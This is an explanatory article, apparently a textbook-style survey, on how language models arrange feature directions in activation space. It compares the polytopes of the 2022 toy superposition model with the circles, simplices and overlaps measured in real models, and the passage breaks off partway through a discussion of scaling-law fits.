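# Predicted polytope geometry and the feature geometry observed in language models

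## Features as directions and the question of how they are arranged

Feature geometry is the study of how a neural network arranges in space the properties of its input that it represents. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to use a trained network's internal numbers to work out what the network computes. Most of this work is on language models, the networks behind chat assistants, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text.

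A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. A stack of layers then rewrites the list, mixing in information from other tokens, and the final version determines the prediction. The list at any one stage is an activation vector. A vector of two numbers can be drawn on paper as a point, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Real models use a few thousand numbers per token, which is too many to draw, but the formulas for length, angle and projection work the same way. Researchers call the space of these vectors activation space, and they call a single coordinate of a layer a neuron.

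The coordinates come without labels: nothing in the design reserves the 1,207th number for verbs. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that meaning sits in directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this token is a month" or "this passage is in French", and each feature $i$ has its own fixed vector $w_i$, its feature direction. The activation vector is then approximately a weighted sum,

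$$h \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d,$$

where $f_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present and equals zero when it is absent. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the familiar example from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". That arithmetic works if gender and royalty each have a direction. Only the sum is linear, though. Deciding whether a passage is sarcastic may take a very convoluted computation, and the hypothesis covers only how the network writes down the answer. Nor is there a settled definition of a feature; Elhage and colleagues weigh three and lean towards one without committing to it.

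If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, the network could read each one without interference, but a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ such directions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, contrasts the thousands of dimensions in each layer with the millions of distinct concepts a model seems to know. The figure of millions is an impression, not a count, but the names of people, towns, drugs and software libraries alone would fill a few thousand dimensions.

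Two mathematical facts make the difficulty less severe than it looks. First, if directions need only be nearly perpendicular, with pairwise overlaps below some small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the number that fit grows exponentially with the dimension $n$, roughly as $e^{c\varepsilon^2 n}$ for some constant $c$. Second, features are sparse, meaning that most of the $f_i$ are zero for any given input. A sentence about a tax return, for example, involves few of the features a model can represent. Compressed sensing theory shows that, with a suitable set of directions, one can recover $s$ active features out of $m$ candidates using only about $s \log(m/s)$ dimensions. Sparsity is essential because, when many features are active at once, the small overlaps between their directions can add up and make the features unreadable.

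### Superposition and interference

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so that their directions cannot all be orthogonal. The price is interference: an active feature affects the readout of any other feature whose direction is not orthogonal to its own. The smallest instructive case, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through, has three features in two dimensions. Place three arrows of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees to one another, say

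$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

A feature's reading is the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For arrows of length 1, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. So when only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the other two, even though they are absent.

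A ReLU (rectified linear unit) fixes this when only one feature is active. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Features in this example are never negative, so a negative reading can only be interference, and the ReLU removes it. Recovery of the active feature is then exact, whatever its strength. As more features become active, recovery gets worse and eventually fails.

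| Active features (strength 1) | Activation vector | Raw readings for 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the three arrows cancel, so the activation vector is the same as if nothing had been present. No method of reading the vector can distinguish the two cases.

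Removing positive interference takes a bias, a constant that the network adds to each reading before the ReLU. If five directions in the plane point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the ReLU alone lets a reading of 0.31 through. If the network instead writes and reads each feature with the same vector, lengthened so that its squared length is 1.45, and sets the bias to −0.45, a feature at full strength gives a reading of 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its neighbours' readings are 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45, which is about zero. The bias also weakens or removes faint features. A feature present at strength 0.5 gives a reading of about 0.28, and one fainter than 0.31 gives zero.

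Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected squared error for the simplest arrangement, two features pointing in opposite directions along a line. Each feature is present independently with probability $p$. A network that uses the line for one feature and always reports the other as absent has an expected error of $p$. A network that stores both makes errors only when both are present, so its expected error is $2p^2$. Storing both gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p = 0.01$ it cuts the error fifty-fold. This result depends on the ReLU. The best purely linear readout explains only half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, so a poor score on a linear test does not prove that a feature is missing.

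Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things, as neurons commonly do. But polysemanticity can occur without superposition. If two features lie along separate neuron axes and both are rotated by 45 degrees in the same plane, each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions remain perpendicular and the features don't interfere. The angles between feature directions determine whether features are in superposition, which is why researchers are interested in their geometry.

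### How researchers measure the arrangement

The basic measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. How to interpret a value in between depends on the dimension. A cosine of 0.3 would be unremarkable in the plane, where two random directions can easily have a cosine of 0.5, but it would be a strong sign of a relationship in 4,096 dimensions, where random pairs typically have cosines of about 0.016 in size (one divided by the square root of the dimension).

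Pairwise numbers do not show a shape, so researchers use principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of points spreads most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the points on the first two components gives the two-dimensional view that preserves the most spread. Twelve vectors, one for each month, can spread over as many as eleven dimensions, so such a plot may leave out up to nine. A ring in the plot can be the projection of a shape that is not flat, so how much of the total spread the two components capture matters as much as the ring.

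Both methods presuppose that one already has the vectors. In the worked examples above, the directions were known from the start. A trained network supplies only activation vectors, and the researcher has to infer the directions behind them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for this. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. For an activation vector $x$ it computes, in the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026),

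$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first step turns $x$ into a list $f$ of coefficients, usually with many more entries than $x$. A function $\sigma$, such as the ReLU, sets most of them to zero. The second step adds up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which form the dictionary, weighted by these coefficients. Training minimises the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$. In the classic version, it also penalises the sum of the coefficients, which favours reconstructing each activation from few directions.

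The dictionary's columns may not be the network's own feature directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that an SAE does not reveal a unique feature basis. Levine explains that classical theorems guarantee recovery of the true dictionary, up to the order and scale of its columns, when the activations are exactly sparse and the combinations of active features are well spread. Features in a language model violate the second condition because they tend to occur together. Levine lists as an open problem when an SAE finds the true directions under such correlations, and when it merges two that often co-occur into one. Evidence about geometry that rests on SAE columns is therefore uncertain, especially for claims about related features.

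Researchers can read the vectors in a language model's unembedding matrix directly from the weights, without having to infer them. The matrix holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, such as "dog" or "Tuesday". In its last step, the model multiplies the final activation vector by this matrix. The dot product of the activation with a token's vector gives that token's score, and the scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. Levine describes work by Park, Choe and Veitch, who use the matrix to estimate an alternative to the ordinary dot product, under which concepts that vary independently should be orthogonal. Two studies can therefore disagree about whether a pair of directions is orthogonal because they measure angles differently.

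None of these measurements shows that the network uses what the researcher has found. A PCA plot shows only how the points are arranged. A probe is a linear formula that predicts a property from the activation vector. For a model given "The keys on the table" and predicting the next verb, a probe may correctly predict that the subject is plural by detecting something that only correlates with plurality. Steering is a stronger test. The researcher changes the activations during a run, for instance by adding a vector to the one at "table", and checks whether "are" becomes more probable relative to "is". Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale, with successful reading near the bottom and successful intervention near the top.

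### Three meanings of "polytope"

Polytopes generalise polygons and polyhedra to any number of dimensions. Papers on neural networks use the word "polytope" for three different objects.

Elhage and colleagues describe the arrangement of feature directions around the origin as a shape. If each direction is drawn as an arrow and the tips are treated as corners, three arrows 120 degrees apart make a triangle centred on the origin. The angle between two arrows determines how much the features interfere, so choosing a shape is the same as choosing how features share dimensions. Their 2022 prediction is about these shapes, particularly uniform polytopes, whose corners are all equivalent.

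In work on categories, a polytope's corners are the vectors for a category's members. "Animal", for example, is the convex hull of the vectors for "dog", "cat", "horse" and so on, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), summarising that work, describes the hull as typically a simplex: a segment for two members, a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four. This simplex need not surround the origin, and its corners need not be arranged to minimise interference, so a tetrahedron of animals does not by itself confirm the 2022 result. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that category polytopes differ from the regular ones in the toy model.

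*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) uses "polytope" in yet another sense. Each ReLU neuron is on for some activations and off for others, and a flat boundary separates the two sets. A layer's boundaries together divide the space into convex regions, and within each region the layer acts as a single linear map plus a constant. These regions are the paper's polytopes, and the studies of months, categories and feature clusters are not about them.

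### Prediction and observation

In the 2022 toy model, features that shared dimensions formed digons, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, which keep interference low. In language models, researchers have reported weekdays and months on circles (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024), simplices for categories, and clusters of related features, which interfere more because they lie close together. The toy features were independent, equally important and equally sparse, whereas features of real text are correlated and vary in importance and sparsity. Is this difference in the data enough to explain the difference in shape, and how much of the toy model's geometry can be expected in a large model?

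## The 2022 toy model and the polytopes it formed

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues compresses a long list of feature values into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the long list. The long list stands for the neurons of an imagined, much larger network with a separate neuron for every feature, and the short list stands for a layer of the real, smaller network. Because the researchers generate the feature values themselves, they know every feature in advance and can read its direction from the trained weights without a sparse autoencoder.

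### The network and its data

Each input is a vector $x$ of $n$ feature values. Each value $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the basic version, the features are independent. The uniform distribution was an arbitrary choice, and *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural.

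A matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, compresses the input into $h = Wx$. Column $i$ of $W$ is $w_i$, the direction of feature $i$. The network reads the features back with the transpose of the same matrix, adds a bias to each reading and applies a ReLU:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The entry of $W^\top W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product $w_i \cdot w_j$. The diagonal therefore holds the squared lengths of the feature directions, and the other entries hold the interference between each pair. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the squared error, in which each feature counts in proportion to its importance $I_i$:

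$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

Rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change their dot products, so it doesn't change the model's outputs. Training therefore determines the shape the directions form, through their lengths and the angles between them, but not the orientation of that shape.

As a control, Toy Models of Superposition trained the same network without the ReLU. One comparison used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before it. The linear network stored the five most important features at right angles and ignored the rest at every sparsity level. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. It did not change how it stored the most important features until the data were very sparse.

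With five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues could plot how the arrangement changed as the features became sparser. When all features were always active, the model represented the two most important at right angles and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity, the four most important formed two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon.

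### Why negative interference is free

The reason for these shapes lies in the loss, which one can split according to how many features are active in an input:

$$L = S^n L_0 + (1-S)S^{n-1} L_1 + \dots + (1-S)^n L_n.$$

Here $L_k$ is the loss on inputs with exactly $k$ active features. When $S$ is close to 1, the first two terms dominate. $L_0$ is the loss on the empty input and penalises only positive biases, so the interesting term is $L_1$. If the one active feature has strength 1, it takes the form

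$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2.$$

The first sum measures how well the network reconstructs the active feature. With zero bias, a feature whose direction has length 1 adds nothing to this sum, and a feature that the network does not represent adds its full importance. The second sum measures the error from nonzero outputs for absent features. In the linear network, the corresponding term is $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$, so an overlap of −0.5 adds as much loss as one of +0.5, and storing more features than dimensions never helps. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add no loss, and with a slightly negative bias, neither do small positive ones.

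If all features are equally important, the network stores a fixed number of them at length 1, and the biases are zero, then the first sum is constant. Minimising the loss then means placing points on a sphere so that a penalty summed over all pairs is as small as possible. This is a generalised version of the Thomson problem, the problem of finding how electrons confined to the surface of a sphere settle when they repel one another. The Thomson problem has known solutions for small numbers of points. The toy model's version has what Elhage and colleagues call a slightly unusual energy function.

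Electrons repel each other at any distance, but the toy model's penalty is zero for any two directions at least 90 degrees apart, so many arrangements have zero total penalty. A classical result in geometry describes all of them. If every pair in a set of vectors meets at 90 degrees or more, the set splits into mutually perpendicular groups, each with at most one more vector than it has dimensions. A digon (two opposite points) has two vectors in one dimension, a triangle has three in two, and a tetrahedron has four in three. At most $2m$ vectors fit in $m$ dimensions this way, and only $m$ perpendicular digons reach that limit. With more than $2m$ vectors, some pair must meet at an acute angle, and the network either incurs a penalty for the positive interference or removes it with a bias.

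Inputs with two active features break the ties. If both features in a digon are active at strength 1, they cancel, giving a squared error of 2. Two active features in a triangle are each reconstructed as 0.5, giving a squared error of only 0.5, but triangles hold fewer features per dimension than digons.

The one-feature term is a good guide when each direction overlaps with only a few others, even though inputs with a single active feature are unusual. With 400 features, each active 1% of the time, an average input has four active features. But when overlap is sparse, an active feature can disturb only the few features it overlaps with, and two of those are seldom active together. Training tends to produce such sparse overlap, as the next experiment shows.

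### Four hundred identical features

*Toy Models of Superposition* studies uniform superposition by training networks with $n = 400$ equally important features and $m = 30$ dimensions, varying the sparsity across networks. It reports that the exact values of $n$ and $m$ hardly matter as long as $n$ is much larger than $m$, and that doubling $m$ doubles the number of stored features.

*Toy Models of Superposition* first measured the average number of dimensions per stored feature. A stored feature has a direction of length about 1 and an ignored feature one of length about 0, so the sum of the squared lengths roughly counts the stored features. Dividing the number of dimensions, $m$, by that sum gives the average. As sparsity rose, the average fell, with a plateau at 1 and another at 1/2 that covered a wide range of sparsity. At 1/2, the network stores about 60 of its 400 features. The weights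 showed these 60 features arranged in opposite pairs, and 60 is the most directions that fit in 30 dimensions without any two having a positive dot product.

An average can hide a mixture, so they also defined a dimensionality for each single feature:

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

Here $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores feature $i$, and the denominator adds up how much every feature, including $i$ itself, projects onto the direction of feature $i$. $D_i$ is 1 for a feature that has a direction to itself and between 0 and 1 for a feature that shares one.

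When all directions in a shape have the same length, that length cancels, and $D_i$ is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines. In a triangle, each direction has a cosine of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the other two, so

$$D = \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14} = \frac23.$$

In a pentagon, the two neighbours have a cosine of 0.309 and the two far corners −0.809. The squares are 0.095 and 0.655, and

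$$D = \frac{1}{1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655)} = \frac{1}{2.5} = \frac25.$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* plotted $D_i$ for every feature at every sparsity level. The points gathered on a few horizontal lines, each of which matched a shape.

| Shape | Points | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature | Positive overlap between directions | Features that 30 dimensions would hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
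| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | None | 40 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | None | 45 |
| Digon | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | None | 60 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | Yes | 75 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | Yes | 80 |

A square antiprism is a cube with its top face rotated 45 degrees. There was also a line at 0 for features that the network did not represent. The researchers expected another line at 1, but when features are always active, any rotated mixture of them works equally well, so the individual features can't be identified from the weights.

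Researchers at two other organizations got similar results with their own code, which they wrote from the description in an early draft, so the pattern does not come from a coding error in the original work. In comments published with the paper, Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI report plots similar to the one of feature dimensionality, and Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reports reproducing the uniform-superposition result.

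### Small shapes in perpendicular subspaces

None of the shapes in the table needs more than three dimensions, although the network had 30. The tegum product explains why. This operation places two polytopes in perpendicular subspaces around a common centre and combines their corners. Three digons, one along each axis of three-dimensional space, give an octahedron. A triangle in the horizontal plane and a digon along the vertical axis give a triangular bipyramid, with three corners around the equator and one at each pole.

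The triangular bipyramid, the Thomson solution for five points, has two kinds of corner. The three equatorial directions overlap only with one another and have a dimensionality of 2/3 each, while the two poles overlap only with each other and have 1/2 each. The total is $3 \times \tfrac23 + 2 \times \tfrac12 = 3$. Elhage and colleagues accordingly found points at 2/3 and 1/2 in the plot, rather than at the 3/5 that five equivalent corners would give. The pentagonal bipyramid, the solution for seven points, likewise appears as five features at 2/5 and two at 1/2.

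A 30-dimensional arrangement can then be a tegum product of many small pieces, such as 30 digons or 15 pentagons. Features in different pieces are perpendicular, so each feature can interfere only with the few others in its own piece. "Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that training ends in such arrangements because several interferences at once could produce a very high loss. Below the limit of $2m$ features, the classical result already guarantees the split into perpendicular groups, provided the network avoids positive overlap altogether. Above the limit, for pentagons and antiprisms, the paper observes the split and gives a plausible reason for it, but no proof.

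The same algebra describes what information a shape loses. Projecting three perpendicular feature axes along the diagonal (1, 1, 1) turns them into a triangle in a plane. The network loses the average of the three features, so it can't distinguish all three being active at equal strength from none being active. "Toy Models of Superposition" argues that this is the best single direction to discard for rare, independent features of equal importance, because all three are hardly ever active together. Projecting $k$ axes along their diagonal gives a simplex with $k$ corners.

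### Features that differ in importance or frequency

Real features are not identical, so *Toy Models of Superposition* also examines features that differ. The smallest example has two features and one dimension. The paper fixes one feature's importance at 1, varies the other's from 0.1 to 10, and varies the probability of being active from 1 down to 0.01, with ten networks trained for each combination. The second feature was either absent, stored opposite the first, or had the dimension to itself, with abrupt boundaries between these outcomes. The paper also derives a formula for the loss of each arrangement, and the best arrangement changes where two of these loss curves cross.

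The pentagon also gives way to another arrangement when their loss curves cross. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, networks trained on five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon. When one feature was made active more often, the other four directions moved away from it, and when it was made active less often, they moved closer. The pentagon deformed smoothly until that feature was active about 2.5 times less often than the others, or roughly 2% of the time. The best solution then changed to two perpendicular digons, with the rare feature dropped. Positive interference between neighbours adds to the pentagon's loss, while the two digons have no such interference. Once the fifth feature is rare enough, ignoring it adds less loss than the interference does.

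Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains the network, often failed to move from one shape to the other, so the authors trained each network several times and kept the version with the lowest loss. A single run may therefore show a shape that is not optimal.

### Features that occur together

Correlation matters more for language, where features come in groups. *Toy Models of Superposition* simulated two extreme forms of it. In a correlated set, one random draw decides whether all the features are zero or all are active, as might happen with fur, ears and eyes in pictures of animals. The strengths of the active features still vary independently. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

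With four features in two dimensions, two correlated pairs ended with the members of each pair at right angles. Two anticorrelated pairs ended with the members of each pair opposite each other, forming digons. The ReLU removes the interference in a digon when only one feature is active. Anticorrelated features are never active together, so a digon stores them without error. Correlated features are always active together, so opposite directions would leave only the difference between their strengths, and the ReLU would wipe out the weaker feature. At right angles, the two features do not interfere with each other.

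Six features in two dimensions leave too little room for that. With three correlated pairs, the best networks arranged the six directions as a hexagon, with the members of each pair 60 degrees apart. Each member then adds half its strength to the other's reading, which makes the reading too high. The network still represents both features, and it can correct part of the excess with its bias and the lengths of its directions. Six independent features do not form a hexagon, so this shape results from the correlation.

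If the six features are active more often, even this arrangement breaks down, and the network merges a pair $a$ and $b$ into one direction, the principal component $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, discarding the difference between them. Elhage and colleagues found that no pair merged when features were active up to roughly 5% of the time. One pair merged between roughly 5% and 15%, two between 15% and 20%, and all three between 25% and 50%. Above 50%, the solution was essentially that of principal component analysis. Merging and superposition both reduce the number of dimensions the features need, and the balance between them depends on how correlated and how rare the features are.

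The tendency toward right angles also appeared in a larger network, trained with two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions. The 20 directions together were in superposition, but the ten within each set were nearly perpendicular. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls this arrangement a local almost-orthogonal basis. If real networks share this property, the active features hardly interfere on a narrow range of inputs where only one set is active, and ordinary tools such as PCA become trustworthy there. The paper also warns that such local descriptions would not support claims about a model's behaviour on all inputs.

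The shapes form in steps during training. In one run with two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions, the network first found a linear solution resembling PCA and later reached an octahedron. Opposite corners of the octahedron belonged to different sets, so the three features in each set were mutually perpendicular. In large uniform networks, the dimensionality of single features jumped between values, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same moments.

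### How far the shapes depend on the setup

Two later lines of theory help separate what is general in these results from what is specific to this network. The 2022 paper reports, without proof, that the dimensionalities of all features add up to about $m$, and both lines of theory start from this observation.

The dimensionalities add up to at most $m$ because they are bounded by leverage scores, a quantity from numerical linear algebra. If we project all feature directions onto one direction in activation space and add up the squares, each feature accounts for a share of the total. The dimensionality $D_i$ is feature $i$'s share along its own direction, and its leverage score is the largest share it reaches along any direction, so $D_i$ can't exceed the leverage score. By a standard theorem, the leverage scores add up to the rank of $W$, which is at most $m$. Fred Zhang, then a doctoral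 student at Berkeley, pointed out the link to leverage scores in a comment on the paper. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) had proved the bound for the same quantity, which it calls capacity, as Shi and colleagues explain in their survey.

The bound becomes an equality only if every feature has its largest share along its own direction. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences of this restrictive condition with the matrix $F = WW^\top$, which it calls the frame operator. Equality requires every $w_i$ to be an eigenvector of $F$, so $F$ stretches it without turning it. Directions with different stretching factors must be perpendicular, so the features fall into mutually perpendicular clusters, each with its own factor $\lambda$. Within a cluster the directions form a tight frame, which means that their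 squared projections onto any unit vector in the subspace they span sum to $\lambda$. With arrows of length 1, the triangle has $\lambda = 3/2$ and the digon has $\lambda = 2$.

We can now derive the fractions in the table without computing any cosines. If $p$ directions of length 1 form a tight frame in $d$ dimensions, their projections add up to $p$ and are spread evenly over the $d$ dimensions. So $\lambda = p/d$, and each feature has a dimensionality of $1/\lambda = d/p$. For eight points in three dimensions, this is 3/8.

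All of this depends on the dimensionalities adding up to the rank. Ivanov and colleagues tested this condition in 3,200 training runs with 1,024 equally important features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and sparsity from 0 to 0.99, but they did not derive it from the loss. The sum was close to $m$ throughout, falling slightly short at high sparsity, where a few features spread over several clusters. They acknowledge that they have verified the condition only in toy models, and that their results there are especially clean because the network is an autoencoder.

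Even where the condition holds, it does not single out the polytopes. A cube and a square antiprism both have eight corners in three dimensions, and both can be tight frames with a dimensionality of 3/8, but the ReLU favours the antiprism. Suppose the corners are at distance 1 from the centre and the antiprism's height makes it a tight frame. Each corner of the cube then has three neighbours with a cosine of 1/3, so its squared positive overlaps sum to 0.33. Each corner of the antiprism has two neighbours at 1/3 and two at 0.14, which gives 0.26. The total squared overlap is the same for both shapes, but more of the antiprism's comes from negative overlaps, which add nothing to the loss.

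The theorem also leaves the size of the clusters open. Sixty directions spread over all 30 dimensions as one large tight frame would satisfy it as well as 30 digons do. Both arrangements also have the same total squared overlap, 60, which is the smallest possible according to the formula Shi and colleagues give for $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, $n(n-m)/m$. A loss that counted only squared overlaps would therefore not favour digons. A loss with a ReLU can favour them, because all the overlap in digons is negative.

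The toy model of Scherlis and colleagues fits this account. It has a quadratic objective, and it favours one large block of features in superposition in cases where the ReLU network forms small polytopes. In their model, very important features get a dimension each, unimportant ones get none, and those in between share dimensions, but only if the feature values have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a bell curve. For values centred on zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power. Sparsity raises it. For a feature that is active with probability $p$ and then spread evenly between −1 and 1, kurtosis equals $1.8/p$, which exceeds 3 whenever $p$ is below 0.6. So sparsity leads to shared dimensions under both objectives, but the small polytopes depend on the ReLU.

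Changes within the ReLU family matter too. Redwood Research found that the boundaries between storing, sharing and dropping a feature look quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case of two features in one dimension without the bias, and found another solution in which both features point the same way, with weights near $1/\sqrt2$. It occurs when both features are important and often active, even though they are uncorrelated. He also found that the loss can have two minima and that the lower one can be harder to reach.

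In a later note, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of the original authors, looked briefly at when the clean polytopes appear in the uniform experiment. They found that the structure often becomes sharper with more "pressure", their word for the number of features competing for space. The effect was strongest at high sparsity, and longer training also seemed to sharpen the structure. They considered the matter unsettled.

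### The authors' expectations for real networks

When Elhage and colleagues introduced the geometry, they wrote that it seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly specific to the toy model. In their closing discussion, they expected superposition to generalise beyond the toy model, along with the division between neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. They considered the geometry and the learning dynamics "much more uncertain".

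They also expected superposition in real networks to be non-uniform, and said they were far from a theory of that case. They hoped it would be a deformed version of the uniform one, with occasional jumps between shapes, as in the pentagon experiment. The experiments with correlated features give less support to that hope, because the arrangement there depended on which features occur together and could even be a hexagon, which independent features never form. If text resembles these experiments at all, we would expect a language model to have related features at right angles, side by side or merged, and digons mainly among features that exclude each other.

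Those experiments used at most 20 features, and their correlations were all-or-nothing, whereas words in real text occur together to varying degrees. Prieto and colleagues later trained a toy autoencoder on co-occurrences taken from real text, and others have looked for the polytopes directly in large models.

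## What polytopes would look like in a large model, and the overlaps measured there

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the toy model's shapes would be easy to detect if researchers knew the true feature directions. Cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 0.016, and even the smallest overlap in the table below is about 20 times that.

| Shape | Cosines between its features | Size in standard deviations | Features that 4,096 dimensions hold |
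|---|---|---|---|
| Digon | −1 | 64 | 8,192 |
| Triangle | −0.5 | 32 | 6,144 |
| Tetrahedron | −0.33 | 21 | about 5,460 |
| Pentagon | 0.31 and −0.81 | 20 and 52 | 10,240 |

Chance would not produce such values. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and the largest cosine we would expect among that many random pairs is about 0.11. A simplex with $k$ corners has cosines of $-1/(k-1)$, so simplices with up to nine corners would stand out from chance.

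Moderate random errors in the estimated directions wouldn't hide the shapes either. If each estimate had a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction, every cosine between features would be multiplied by 0.81, so the cosines in a tetrahedron would go from −0.33 to −0.27. Systematic errors are a bigger problem, for example when a sparse autoencoder (SAE) merges two features into one dictionary entry.

Feature dimensionality is a less reliable sign of polytopes. In the toy model, the features in every shape had a dimensionality of at least 3/8. Dimensionalities add up to at most the number of dimensions, so at most 10,922 features in this model can reach 3/8. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is already more than four times that number. With a million features, the average dimensionality can't exceed about 0.004.

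Digons could still exist among a million features. If two features point in exactly opposite directions and overlap with all the others only as much as random directions do, each one's squared cosines with all the features, itself included, add up to about 2 + 244, so its dimensionality is 0.004 instead of 1/2. A search for clustered dimensionalities would miss this digon, but a search for cosines near −1 would find it. By the same bound, the 2022 toy-model shapes, packed into perpendicular subspaces, can hold all of a model's features only if the model stores fewer than about 2.7 features per dimension.

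### Overlaps between token vectors

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured overlaps in real models to explain why a language model's loss falls roughly as a power law as the model grows. They suspected that interference was responsible.

They started from the 2022 toy model but made some features more frequent than others. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a standard training method that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. With ordinary weight decay, the network stored about as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest. With a reversed version that pushed every feature direction towards length 1, it stored all of them.

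In the first regime, weak superposition, the loss comes from the dropped features and depends on how often they occur. If the $i$-th most frequent feature occurs with probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls roughly as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. Other frequency distributions didn't produce a power law.

In strong superposition, where the network stores every feature, the loss comes from interference and depends much less on feature frequencies. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 10,240 features and a width $m$ of between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. They fitted the loss as $1/m^{\alpha_m}$ and found exponents of 1.01 ± 0.05 for frequencies that fell exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 for a linear decline. Doubling the width therefore roughly halved the loss. The exponent rose above 1 only when a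 few features were much more frequent than the others.

The explanation is geometric. Spread over all pairs, the smallest possible total squared overlap of $n$ directions of length 1 comes to an average of

$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)},$$

which is close to $1/m$ when $n$ is much larger than $m$. The loss squares the errors that these overlaps cause, so it also falls as $1/m$.

In these networks, Liu and colleagues found that the most strongly stored features, roughly $m^2/2$ of them, mostly had overlaps of similar size, whereas in small polytopes each feature overlaps with only a few others. The overlaps varied less than those of random directions, especially when all features were about equally frequent. This is close to an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair of directions has the same absolute cosine. The reversed weight decay may have contributed, since the 2022 experiments had no such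 push towards length 1. Still, the result suggests that whether small polytopes form depends on how many features the network has to store, even when the features are uniform.

For real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its vector in the unembedding matrix as the feature direction. They tested four families of open models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters: OPT from Meta, GPT-2 from OpenAI, Qwen2.5 from Alibaba and Pythia from EleutherAI. Although the models had far more tokens than dimensions, none of the token vectors had shrunk to zero, so they placed these models in the strong regime. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$, but the data were noisy and Liu and colleagues did not fit a line.

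They also evaluated the models on four text collections and fitted the losses with

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0,$$

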